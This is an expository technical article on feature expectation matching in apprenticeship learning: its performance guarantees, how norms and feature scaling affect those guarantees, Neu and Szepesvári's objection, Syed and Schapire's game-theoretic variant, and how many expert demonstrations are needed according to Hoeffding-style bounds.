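# Performance guarantees and sample complexity of feature expectation matching

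## The setting and what the guarantee promises

Feature expectation matching is a method for learning a task from demonstrations. An expert, usually a person, performs the task while a program records the situations that arise. The program adds up a few measurable quantities over the recordings, such as the time a car spends in each lane, and then searches for a way of acting that produces nearly the same totals. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced the method and proved the first guarantee for it.

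Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, needs a score for every situation, and engineers often cannot specify those scores. A driver, for example, trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers but did not believe they could state the exact weight of each factor. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that naming the factors is much easier. The designer therefore lists the factors, and the method treats their weights as unknown.

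### States, policies and discounting

A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ, and a reward R(s) for each state. The learner has all of these except the reward.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it from a random start state produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general that sum is 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. The value of a policy is its expected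 total discounted reward.

The running example is a small driving task adapted from Abbeel and Ng's simulator. A car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic. Three of the driver's five actions steer to one of the lanes. The other two take the car off the road on the left or the right, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The original simulator runs at ten steps a second, so a discount factor of 0.9 would give an effective horizon of only about one second. The example has one decision per second, which extends the horizon to ten seconds.

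### Features and their expected totals

Features, written φ(s), are k known numerical measurements of a state, each between 0 and 1. The driving task has k = 15 features, each equal to 1 when its description fits the state and 0 otherwise. Five indicate whether the car is in the left, middle or right lane, off the road to the left, or off the road to the right. The other ten indicate the distance to the closest car in the same lane, in whole car lengths from −7 to +2, with zero meaning a collision.

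The central assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where the learner never sees the weight vector w. A budget B limits the size of the weights. Abbeel and Ng limit the sum of the absolute weights to B = 1, which keeps the reward of any state between −1 and 1. Under any one reward within that budget, the values of two policies in the example differ by at most 10.

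The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are a vector of k numbers, the expected discounted total of each feature. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call the name somewhat misleading because it leaves out the summing and the discounting. In the example, each entry lies between 0 and 10. A car that never leaves the right lane scores 10 on the right-lane feature and 0 on the other four positions. The five position entries add up to 10 for every policy.

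A policy's value depends on these totals and on nothing else about the policy:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The first line defines value, and the second substitutes the assumed form of the reward. The third moves w outside the sum and the expectation, because the weights are the same at every step of every trajectory. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value under any weights, even if they choose different actions in the same states.

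### Mixed policies

Suppose one policy always keeps left and another always keeps right. On a two-lane road, their totals for the left and right lanes are (10, 0) and (0, 10), ignoring the time it takes to change lanes. An expert who spends a quarter of the time on the left has totals (2.5, 7.5), which neither policy matches. A mixed policy can match them by drawing "keep left" with probability 1/4 or "keep right" with probability 3/4 before setting off, then following the drawn policy to the end. Its feature expectations are the two policies' totals weighted by these probabilities, ¼(10, 0) + ¾(0, 10) = (2.5, 7.5).

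By the same argument, mixing any list of policies πⱼ with any probabilities λⱼ gives feature expectations Σⱼ λⱼ μ(πⱼ). Mixing can therefore reach every weighted average of the listed policies' feature expectations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the reachable feature expectations as a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies (those that pick one fixed action in each state). Any point in the polytope can be reached by mixing at most k + 1 policies, which is 16 in the driving task.

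The draw has to happen once, at the start. A driver who tossed the coin again at every step would weave across the road, and on a three-lane highway would keep crossing a middle lane that neither original policy uses. For a designer who dislikes the initial draw, Syed and colleagues give an exact conversion into a single ordinary policy. It uses occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state, here split by the action taken there and written xⱼ(s, a) for policy j. The converted policy takes action a in state s with probability

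Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, a) / Σₐ′ Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, a′).

The proof uses a balance condition, in which the discounted visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. This condition is linear, so an average of occupancies satisfies it too, and every solution is the occupancy of some ordinary policy. In the lane example, all the time in the left lane comes from the keep-left policy, so under the rule a car in that lane stays there.

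### The matching loop

Abbeel and Ng's method first estimates the expert's feature expectations μ_E, then builds its list of policies one at a time. The estimate is the average of the discounted feature totals over m demonstrations, each an independent trajectory recorded from the expert.

1. Choose any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin t.
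3. If t is at most ε, the tolerated gap, stop.
4. Otherwise treat w · φ(s) as the reward and plan, that is, compute the best policy for it.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from behaviour, but the inferred reward is only a working guess. Geometrically, the step finds the direction in which the expert's point lies furthest beyond the points found so far. A support vector machine uses the same computation to separate two classes of data. Planning then returns the corner of the polytope that lies furthest in that direction. The loop never has to list all the corners, which would be impractical because five actions in a hundred states already allow about 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies.

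The stopping rule works because the margin t also equals the distance from the expert's point to the nearest weighted average of the points on the list. Once t is at most ε, some mixture lies within ε of the expert. A quadratic program, a routine kind of optimisation, finds the mixture's probabilities.

In the two-lane road example, the loop starts with "keep left", whose feature expectations are (10, 0), while the expert's are (2.5, 7.5). The weights that best separate the two are about (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 10.6. Planning for these weights gives "keep right", at (0, 10). The expert's point lies on the segment between the two policies, so no weights give the expert a lead over both, and the margin is zero. The loop ends with a mixture of ¼ "keep left" and ¾ "keep right".

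Abbeel and Ng also give a version called the projection method, which doesn't need the quadratic program. It keeps a running average point and uses the difference between the expert's point and that average as the next weights. It then plans a new policy with those weights and moves the average along the line towards that policy's point, stopping where it is closest to the expert's point. Zahavy and colleagues later recognised this as an instance of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general convex optimisation method from 1956.

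### What the learner achieves

The loss against the expert is the expert's value minus the learner's, under the true reward. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the demonstrations, the final mixture satisfies

w · μ(learner) ≥ w · μ_E − ε for every w within the budget.

The sample complexity is the number of demonstrations that suffices for this guarantee. The running example sets ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, so the loss must be at most 1, out of a possible 10, with probability at least 0.95 over repetitions of the whole exercise. The normalised accuracy, ε(1 − γ), is the tolerated loss as a fraction of the largest possible total, which is 0.1 here.

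The guarantee holds for every w in the class, which includes the true weights, so the learner does nearly as well as the expert without knowing them. The true weights generally can't be identified. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this difficulty to an early observation by Ng and Russell that many rewards explain the same behaviour, including the reward that is zero everywhere. They conclude that the value a learner loses under the true reward is a better measure of success than the distance between the learned and true rewards. Feature expectation matching controls this loss of value directly.

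The expert does not have to be optimal either. The driver on the two-lane road is not the best driver for anyone who prefers one lane to the other, yet the mixture matches that driver exactly. A suboptimal expert may lead step 2 to return w = 0 and t = 0, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count as a weakness in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. It is a weakness for someone who wants to know the expert's reward, but for someone who wants a policy, a zero margin means that the loop has succeeded.

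Syed and Schapire point out that a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does about as well as the expert, even when the expert does badly. They tested the projection method in a driving game with a demonstrator who drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. The learned policy reproduced the demonstrator's speed, collision rate and off-road rate. Their own algorithm avoided every collision when given the same demonstrations, but it requires the user to specify in advance which features are good and which are bad.

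Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment gives a sense of how close a match looks in practice. One of them drove in each of several styles for two minutes, the loop ran for 30 rounds, and they selected one policy from the list by inspection. For a "nice" driver, who avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and a "nasty" one, who hits as many cars as possible, they report these shares of time:

| Driver | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
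|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, demonstrated | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| Nice, learned | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| Nasty, demonstrated | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| Nasty, learned | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |

In the running example, multiplying the shares by the effective horizon of 10 gives the feature expectations. Under a reward with weight 0.5 on the right lane and −0.5 on collisions, the nice demonstrator earns 2.99 and the learner 3.02. If the true reward were 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, the learner would earn 0.90 against the demonstrator's 1.33, a loss of 0.42, which is within the tolerance. Under a reward for the middle lane alone, the nasty learner falls 1.47 short of its demonstrator, which is outside the tolerance, although the authors judged the imitation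 a success in every style.

That result does not contradict the guarantee, because Abbeel and Ng ran a single selected policy. For each reward, some policy on the final list does nearly as well as the expert, but which policy that is may depend on the reward. Only the mixture does nearly as well as the expert for every reward. If a designer picks one policy by eye, the quality of the result depends on the designer's judgement of what matters.

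### The assumptions

The guarantee rests on five conditions.

- The designer knows the features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. With a separate feature for every pair of state and action this would hold for any reward at all, at the price of an enormous k.
- The weights respect a stated budget. Without one the guarantee would be empty, since doubling the weights doubles the loss.
- The demonstrations are independent trajectories of one fixed expert policy, from the same distribution of starting states that the learner will face. Successive moments of one drive resemble each other, so a long recording does not count as many demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's two-minute drives had 1,200 samples each but amount to m = 1, far too few for their own theorem to apply.
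- The learner knows the environment, meaning the transition probabilities, or has a faithful simulator. Demonstrations supply the expert's totals, but computing what a new policy would do takes a model of how the traffic responds.
- A planner can find the best policy, or nearly the best, for any weights that the loop proposes. Each round calls it once and then computes the new policy's feature expectations, and Syed and Schapire identify these as the two expensive steps.

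## Choosing the scale and sign of the features

The learner rarely matches the expert's feature totals exactly. How far its reward can fall below the expert's depends on the remaining gap and the reward weights, and the size of the weights depends on the units the designer uses for each feature.

### From a feature gap to a loss of reward

Let d = μ(π) − μ_E be the gap, a vector with one entry per feature. Value is w · μ, so the learner's value differs from the expert's by w · d, and

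|w · d| ≤ |w₁||d₁| + |w₂||d₂| + … + |w_k||d_k|.

Replacing every |dᵢ| by the largest of them, written ‖d‖_∞, can only raise the right-hand side. What is left to add up is the absolute weights, whose sum is the 1-norm ‖w‖₁. Hence

|w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₁ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖_∞.

A similar inequality holds when Euclidean length, the 2-norm, measures both vectors:

|w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂.

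This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To prove it, we scale both vectors to length 1 and call them u and v. Since (|uᵢ| − |vᵢ|)² ≥ 0, |uᵢvᵢ| is at most (uᵢ² + vᵢ²)/2. Summing over all features gives |u · v| ≤ (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and multiplying by the two original lengths gives the result.

Either way, the loss is at most a bound on the norm of the weights times the gap in feature expectations. If the 1-norm of the weights is at most B, the loss stays within ε as long as the largest gap in any single feature is at most ε/B. If the 2-norm is at most B, a Euclidean gap of at most ε/B gives the same guarantee.

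Neither bound can be improved without knowing more about the weights than their budget. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) show in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that the worst loss over all weight vectors of length at most 1 equals the Euclidean gap. The worst weights point along the gap. Under a 1-norm budget, the worst weights spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest gap.

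The "nasty" driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator shows the difference between limiting the 1-norm and the 2-norm of the reward weights. Over the six reported features, with an effective horizon of 10, the learner's totals are off by 1.47 for the middle lane, 1.06 for the right lane, 0.41 for the left lane and 0.17 for collisions. If the weights have a 1-norm of at most 1, the learner loses at most 1.47, and that happens when all the weight is on the middle lane. With a 2-norm of at most 1, the loss can reach the Euclidean gap of 1.87, under weights of about 0.79 on the middle lane, −0.57 on the right lane, −0.22 on the left lane and −0.09 on collisions. Those weights have a 1-norm of about 1.7, so the 1-norm limit excludes them.

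### Why the original method matches more closely than it has to

Abbeel and Ng combine features between 0 and 1 with the constraint ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 so that every state's reward lies between −1 and 1. This bound follows from applying the 1-norm inequality to a single state, since |w · φ(s)| is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest feature value.

Limiting the 2-norm of the weights to 1 would not keep rewards below 1. For example, fifteen weights of about 0.26 form a vector of length 1, but a state in which all 15 features equal 1 would earn a reward of 3.87. In the driving task, at most one position feature and one distance feature can equal 1 at once, so rewards could reach only about 1.41.

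Having assumed a 1-norm budget, Abbeel and Ng nevertheless ask the learner to come within ε in the 2-norm. The step is valid because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries:

|w · d| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖d‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖d‖₂ ≤ ε.

The 2-norm condition is stricter than necessary when the reward weights are bounded in the 1-norm. Under that bound, it would be enough for each feature expectation to come within ε of the expert's, whereas the 2-norm condition limits all the gaps together. If 15 features have equal gaps, each gap can be at most ε/√15, or about 0.26ε, instead of ε. With k features, the condition is stricter by a factor of up to √k, which raises the number of demonstrations the proof requires.

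Abbeel and Ng knew about the mismatch. Their theorems assume the 1-norm budget, and a footnote says that they run the algorithm with the 2-norm one. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues pairs a 2-norm budget with 2-norm matching, which is consistent. With that pairing, the closer match protects against rewards that spread moderate weights over many features, which is of little use to someone who expects a few features to dominate.

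Such a designer can constrain the 1-norm of the weights in the algorithm itself. Abbeel and Ng point out that their search for the most separating weights needs a quadratic program because it constrains the 2-norm. Limiting the sum of absolute weights instead requires only linear constraints, so the search becomes a linear program. Its margin equals the largest single feature gap of the best mixture found so far.

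### What a change of units does

Multiplying a feature by c and dividing its weight by c changes the norms of the feature and weight vectors, but not the reward in any state or the value of any policy, because (wᵢ/c) × (cφᵢ) = wᵢφᵢ. Dividing a feature by its range under a fixed bound B on the norm of the weights therefore assumes that moving that feature from its lowest to its highest value can change the reward by at most B.

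Suppose the true reward in the driving task puts a weight of −0.5 on a collision feature that is 0 or 1. If the log stores a collision as 0.01 instead of 1, perhaps because the programmer expressed damage as a share of the worst crash imaginable, the true weight becomes −50, since a second spent in collision still reduces the reward by 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the collision total can never exceed 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A designer who requires every total to match within 0.1, a tolerance ten times stricter than in the running example, therefore places no constraint on collisions. A learner that spends the whole drive in collision passes the test against an expert who never touches another car, yet it loses 50 × 0.1 = 5, half of the largest possible loss. The inequality still holds, but the budget on its right-hand side must be at least 50, not the 1 that the designer still assumed.

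Scale also affects the loop before it stops. In Abbeel and Ng's projection method, the working weights are the expert's totals minus the current average's. Suppose the current average is in collision throughout, a gap of 10, and falls short of the expert's right-lane total by 1. The next working reward subtracts 10 for each second in collision and adds 1 for each second in the right lane. If the collision feature is shrunk a hundredfold, the gap is 0.1, and each second in collision subtracts 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, while each second in the right lane still adds 1. The collision penalty is ten thousand times smaller because the scale enters through both the gap and the feature. The planner will then return a policy with almost any number of collisions if that gains a little more time in the right lane.

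Exact matching does not have this problem, because a gap of zero is zero in any units. Units also do not affect the loss from estimating the expert's totals, because if the feature shrinks a hundredfold, the error of the estimate shrinks with it and the weight grows to compensate. The problem comes from accepting a gap of fixed size and from the trade-offs the loop makes before reaching that gap.

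In a task that never ends, adding a constant to a feature changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. (In a task whose trajectories differ in length, it would reward or punish long ones.) A designer can use this freedom to lower the budget. Exactly one of the five position features equals 1 at any moment, so subtracting 1 from all five weights lowers the reward by 1 everywhere. This turns a reward of 1 in each lane and 0 off the road, whose weights add up to 3, into a reward of 0 in each lane and −1 off the road, which needs a budget of only 2.

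### Neu and Szepesvári's objection

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first presented in 2007), Neu and Szepesvári say that Abbeel and Ng's method makes a hidden assumption about the scale of the features. They claim that the guarantee holds only if this scale agrees with that of the true reward.

Their counterexample has two features, each with a true weight of √2/2, or about 0.71, so that the weight vector has length 1. The expert's totals are (0, M) for some positive M, and the learner's are (−ε, M). (The printed version gives the learner's second total as 0, but the algebra that follows needs M.) The Euclidean gap is ε, so the learner passes. Now let the true reward apply those weights to the features multiplied by λ₁ and λ₂. The learner's value as a fraction of the expert's is then

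1 − (λ₁/λ₂) × (ε/M).

With ε = 0.1 and M = 5, the fraction is 0.98 when the two scales are equal and −1 when λ₁ is a hundred times λ₂. It keeps falling without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows. Features between 0 and 1 cannot produce the negative total in this example, but a penalty has the same effect when the first feature has a weight of −0.71 and the learner has a total of +ε.

This does not refute Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, but the reason depends on how the ratio λ₁/λ₂ grows. In the recorded features, the true weights are 0.71λ₁ and 0.71λ₂. If λ₁ rises to 100 while λ₂ stays at 1, the weight vector has length about 71, and the theorem does not apply because it assumes a length of at most 1. If λ₂ falls to 0.01 while λ₁ stays at 1, the weights stay within that limit and the learner loses 0.07, as before. The learner's value as a fraction of the expert's still drops to −1, but only because the expert's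 value has shrunk to 0.035. Neu and Szepesvári consider it natural to demand a good ratio between the two values, but Abbeel and Ng guarantee only a small difference.

The objection is sound as a warning about using the method. Somebody has to know B, and recording features between 0 and 1 does not make B equal to 1. B can't be inferred from the demonstrations either because, as Neu and Szepesvári observe, if a reward explains the expert's behaviour, so does any positive multiple of it. Only the ratio of B to ε matters for the matching, so the designer has to judge how large a loss is tolerable relative to how much the features could be worth.

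The paper's experiments are less conclusive than its argument. Neu and Szepesvári used a 10-by-10 grid in which moves succeed 70 per cent of the time, with five essentially random features and true weights between −1 and 1. The learners saw ten trajectories of 100 steps from an optimal expert. In one condition, they multiplied the feature vector by a random five-by-five matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features, but with different weights.

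They compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin loop (the version that uses the quadratic program) with their own method, which adjusts reward weights until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the expert. They ran their method with three ways of taking a step: the plain gradient; the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy; and RPROP, which adapts its step sizes as it goes. The error is the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. The figures are means, with deviations in brackets:

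| Method | Original features | Transformed features |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin loop | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) |
| Action fitting, plain gradient | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) |
| Action fitting, natural gradient | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) |
| Action fitting, RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) |

The max-margin loop has the largest error in both columns, even though the reported result is for the best policy from its first 100 rounds, which favours it. But its error rises by only 0.023 after the transformation, which is small compared with a deviation of 0.148 on the original features. The error of the plain-gradient version of the paper's own method grows by a much larger factor.

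The experiment also doesn't measure what the guarantee covers. The random matrix mixes the features instead of changing their units, and a nearly singular matrix would require very large weights to express the old reward. The score counts a different action as an error even when it earns the same reward, although feature expectation matching isn't designed to reproduce actions. The results therefore support action fitting when the aim is to copy actions from vaguely specified features, but they don't show how much reward is lost when a feature is badly scaled.

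### Setting a tolerance for each feature

The direct way to answer the objection is to choose a budget B that covers the actual weights. If the shrunken collision feature has a weight of −50 and the right lane has a weight of 0.5, B is 50.5, and every total must match within 1/50.5, or about 0.02, to keep the loss to at most 1. This prevents the large loss from collisions, but it also forces the learner to match the right-lane total within 0.02, even though an error of 1 there would add only 0.5 to the loss.

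Separate limits avoid the waste. Let bᵢ be the largest weight that feature i could carry if it were the only one that mattered, and assume that the shares |wᵢ|/bᵢ add up to at most 1. Then

|w · d| ≤ Σᵢ (|wᵢ|/bᵢ) × bᵢ|dᵢ| ≤ maxᵢ bᵢ|dᵢ|,

so it is enough to match feature i within ε/bᵢ. For the shrunken collision feature b is 100 and the tolerance is 0.01. For the right lane b is 1 and the tolerance is 1. The true weights of −50 and 0.5 each use up half of the allowance, and the loss is at most 50 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

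Matching each feature i within ε/bᵢ is the same as multiplying it by bᵢ and matching the result within ε. In the example, this multiplication turns the collision feature back into 0 or 1. A designer who chooses scales is therefore choosing tolerances, and it may be easier to think directly about how much extra time in collision, and how much in the wrong lane, would be acceptable.

Because the shares are assumed to add up to 1, giving one feature more importance leaves less for the others. A more cautious designer might let every weight reach its own limit at the same time. The bound is then the sum of all the bᵢ|dᵢ|, and this sum must be at most ε. With 15 features and every bᵢ equal to 1, dividing ε equally allows a gap of 0.067 in each feature.

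Even when every feature is coded as 0 or 1, the features can differ greatly in importance. Neu and Szepesvári's other test problem has a sailor crossing a lake in changing wind. Five of its six features have weights between −1 and −4, and the sixth, sailing straight into the wind, has a weight of −100,000. Fitting this reward into a 1-norm budget of 1 requires dividing it by 100,013. An apparently strict tolerance of 0.01 then permits a loss of about 1,000 in the original units, enough to outweigh every preference among the ordinary courses. The huge weight is effectively a prohibition, so that feature needs a tolerance close to zero, while the rest can have ordinary tolerances.

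Neu and Szepesvári address the scaling problem by leaving feature totals out of the objective. Their method plans for a candidate reward, gives better actions higher probability, and compares these probabilities with the expert's choices. The weights only determine the policy. An invertible change of features gives each policy new weights but leaves the set of available policies unchanged, so the best fit stays the same. Using the natural gradient also makes the search path independent of scale, at least for very small steps.

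Neu and Szepesvári later compared five methods in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and exempted only two from the problem of scale: action fitting and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a probability distribution over whole trajectories. At its optimum, the maximum entropy method matches the estimated feature totals exactly, and rescaling the features does not change an exact match.

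Action fitting also has drawbacks. It requires a record of the expert's actions, whereas feature totals can be computed from the states alone if the features describe only states. Unlike feature expectation matching, it assumes that the expert acts optimally for some reward. The optimisation is convex only in special cases, so the search can end in a poor local solution. Similar action probabilities do not by themselves limit the loss of reward, so the simple argument from budget and gap no longer applies.

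### Features with known signs

A designer often knows whether a feature is good, like staying on the road, or bad, like a collision, without knowing its weight. Syed and Schapire use this knowledge in their guarantee. They ask the designer to define every feature so that higher values are better, and they assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Feature values may range from −1 to 1.

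Under these assumptions, w · d is a weighted average of the gaps, so it can't be lower than the lowest gap. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the expert as long as none of its feature totals falls more than ε below the expert's. A total above the expert's does no harm. Ho and colleagues note that the worst case over all such weights is always a single feature, so finding it only requires comparing k numbers.

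Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ, an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst beside the expert, and the value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

The value v* can't be negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy earns at least as much as the expert. Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the two players to choose in either order without changing the value, so some single mixture of policies does at least as well as the expert under all the weights. If a mixture beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive. Suppose the expert's totals are 9 for avoiding collisions and 5 for driving in the right lane, and some policy achieves 10 and 6. That policy gains at least 1 whatever the weights are, but a learner that matched the expert would miss this gain.

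With enough demonstrations and rounds, the policy that their algorithm returns satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε,

where ε also has to cover errors in planning and in the features. The bound is one-sided: it limits how far the learner can fall below the expert and places no ceiling on how far it can rise above.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it plans for the current weights, computes the new policy's feature totals, and multiplies each weight by a factor of at most 1. The factor is smaller for features on which the policy is further ahead of the expert. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, so the features on which the policy lags count for more in the next round. The final mixture gives every round's policy the same probability. The method also works without an expert. If μ_E is set to zero, it looks for the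 policy with the best worst-case value, using only the signs and scales of the features.

For v* to be positive, the learner must be able to beat the expert on every feature at once. In the running example that is impossible even if the designer knows all the signs, because the five position totals always add up to 10. A gain in one position means a loss in another, so v* is zero. Syed and Schapire's driving game has three features without this constraint. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature is ½, ¾ or 1. Each has a range of ½, so none is negligible by construction. Scale also affects v* because v* is a minimum over features. Shrinking one feature a hundredfold would keep v* below a hundredth of that feature's original largest possible total gain.

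If the designer doesn't know the signs, Syed and Schapire list every feature together with its negation and add one feature that is always zero. The running example then has 31 features. A weight of −0.5 on collisions becomes a weight of 0.5 on the negated collision feature, and the zero feature takes any part of the budget that the true weights leave unused. The enlarged list covers every reward in Abbeel and Ng's class, but it forces v* to zero. If the learner exceeds the expert by 1 on some feature, it falls short by 1 on the negation, and the opponent will put all the weight there, so the learner can do no better than match the expert.

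A single such pair is enough to reduce v* to zero. Syed and Schapire advise including both versions of any feature whose sign is uncertain. This is safe, but one uncertain feature then removes the guaranteed improvement on all the others. The learner may still come out ahead on the features with known signs, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Sometimes the mathematics of a task determines the signs. Neu and Szepesvári studied parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each feature indicates the use of one grammar rule, and its weight is the logarithm of a probability. Such a logarithm is never positive, so they negated all the features before applying Syed and Schapire's algorithm.

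If the designer misjudges the sign of a feature's weight, the performance guarantee can fail. Suppose the designer lists speed as good, but the true reward gives it a weight of −0.5 because the road is icy. The expert drives at the middle speed and has a speed total of 7.5. A learner at top speed has a total of 10, so it loses 1.25 on this feature, which is more than the tolerance of 1. The algorithm treats the extra speed as a gain. Two-sided matching within 1 would have limited the loss from speed to 0.5.

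## How many demonstrations are enough

The inequalities above compare the learner with the expert's true feature totals μ_E. The learner has only the average over m demonstrations, written μ̂_E, which misses μ_E by some amount because no two drives are alike. Theorem 2 of Abbeel and Ng gives a number of demonstrations that keeps the miss small enough:

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

In the driving task, this comes to 19,191 demonstrations. A small change to the proof reduces the number to 1,280, and 137 may be enough if the expert drives much the same way every time. Both reductions hold only under certain conditions.

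### The proof for one feature

Take the right-lane feature. Multiplying its discounted total in one demonstration by 1 − γ gives a number X between 0 and 1, the discounted share of the drive that the car spends in the right lane. The m demonstrations give m independent shares with the same mean p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that their average X̄ lies far from p:

P(|X̄ − p| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²).

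The proof starts from the fact that, for any λ > 0, X̄ − p exceeds τ exactly when exp(λm(X̄ − p)) exceeds exp(λmτ). A non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. Because the demonstrations are independent, the mean of exp(λm(X̄ − p)) is a product of m factors, one for each demonstration. A standard lemma for variables confined to an interval of length 1 bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(mλ²/8 − λmτ), and choosing λ = 4τ makes this exp(−2mτ²). The same bound holds for averages that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the 2 in front.

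The bound on the probability of missing p by more than 0.1 is 0.27 with 100 demonstrations and 0.0007 with 400. The bound does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it is the same for a driver who always spends 60 per cent of the time in the right lane as for one who spends either the whole drive there or none of it.

### From one feature to all of them

The probability that at least one of k averages misses by more than τ is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, 2k exp(−2mτ²). This step, the union bound, doesn't require the features to be independent of one another. That matters here, since more time in the right lane always means less time elsewhere. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for m gives

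m = ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²).

At this stage, m grows slowly with the number of features. Going from 15 features to 1,000 raises the logarithm from 6.4 to 10.6. m also grows slowly with the confidence level, because δ is inside the logarithm too. Improving accuracy takes many more demonstrations, because halving τ quadruples m.

It remains to choose τ. The tolerated loss ε has to cover the gap between the expert's true totals and the estimate, plus the gap between the estimate and the learner. Abbeel and Ng allow ε/2 for each and measure both in Euclidean length. A vector of k errors, each at most a, has length at most √k × a, so every total has to be within ε/(2√k) of its true value. In the driving task that is 0.13 out of a possible 10. After multiplication by 1 − γ the tolerance becomes τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k), and

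1/(2τ²) = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))²,

which is the factor in front of the logarithm in the theorem.

So the factor k comes entirely from the √k in the tolerance. Under the 1-norm budget only the largest gap has to stay within ε, so each total may miss by ε/2, or 0.5 in the driving task, whatever the number of features. Then τ = ε(1 − γ)/2 and

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

This gives 1,280 demonstrations instead of 19,191. With 1,000 features, the theorem requires about 2.12 million and the new formula 2,120.

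Later papers pair Hoeffding's inequality with the largest gap in the same way. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does so for learners that must also obey constraints. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) does so for undiscounted average reward per step, so the samples are single states from the expert's long-run behaviour and the factor 1 − γ drops out. Zahavy and colleagues match in Euclidean length and keep the factor k. Their formula also has no 1 − γ, so it applies only to totals already scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

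Even for Euclidean length, the factor k is often pessimistic. Bounding the length from the single errors is tight only when all k errors are equally large, which the driving features largely prevent. At any moment one position feature equals 1 and at most one distance feature does, so the 15 shares in a demonstration add up to at most 2. The mean squared length of the error is therefore at most 1.7/m, compared with up to 3.75/m for 15 unrelated features. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent data, limits how far the length is likely to exceed its mean. Together, these two bounds show that about 5,630 demonstrations bring the Euclidean error within ε/2 with probability 0.95.

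### Does the smaller count hold for the original method?

Syed and Schapire proved the log k count for their own game-playing algorithm. They believed that this part of their analysis also applied to Abbeel and Ng's projection method, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, so they did not claim the count as an advantage over that method. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, stated more firmly that the analysis carries over "with only minor changes".

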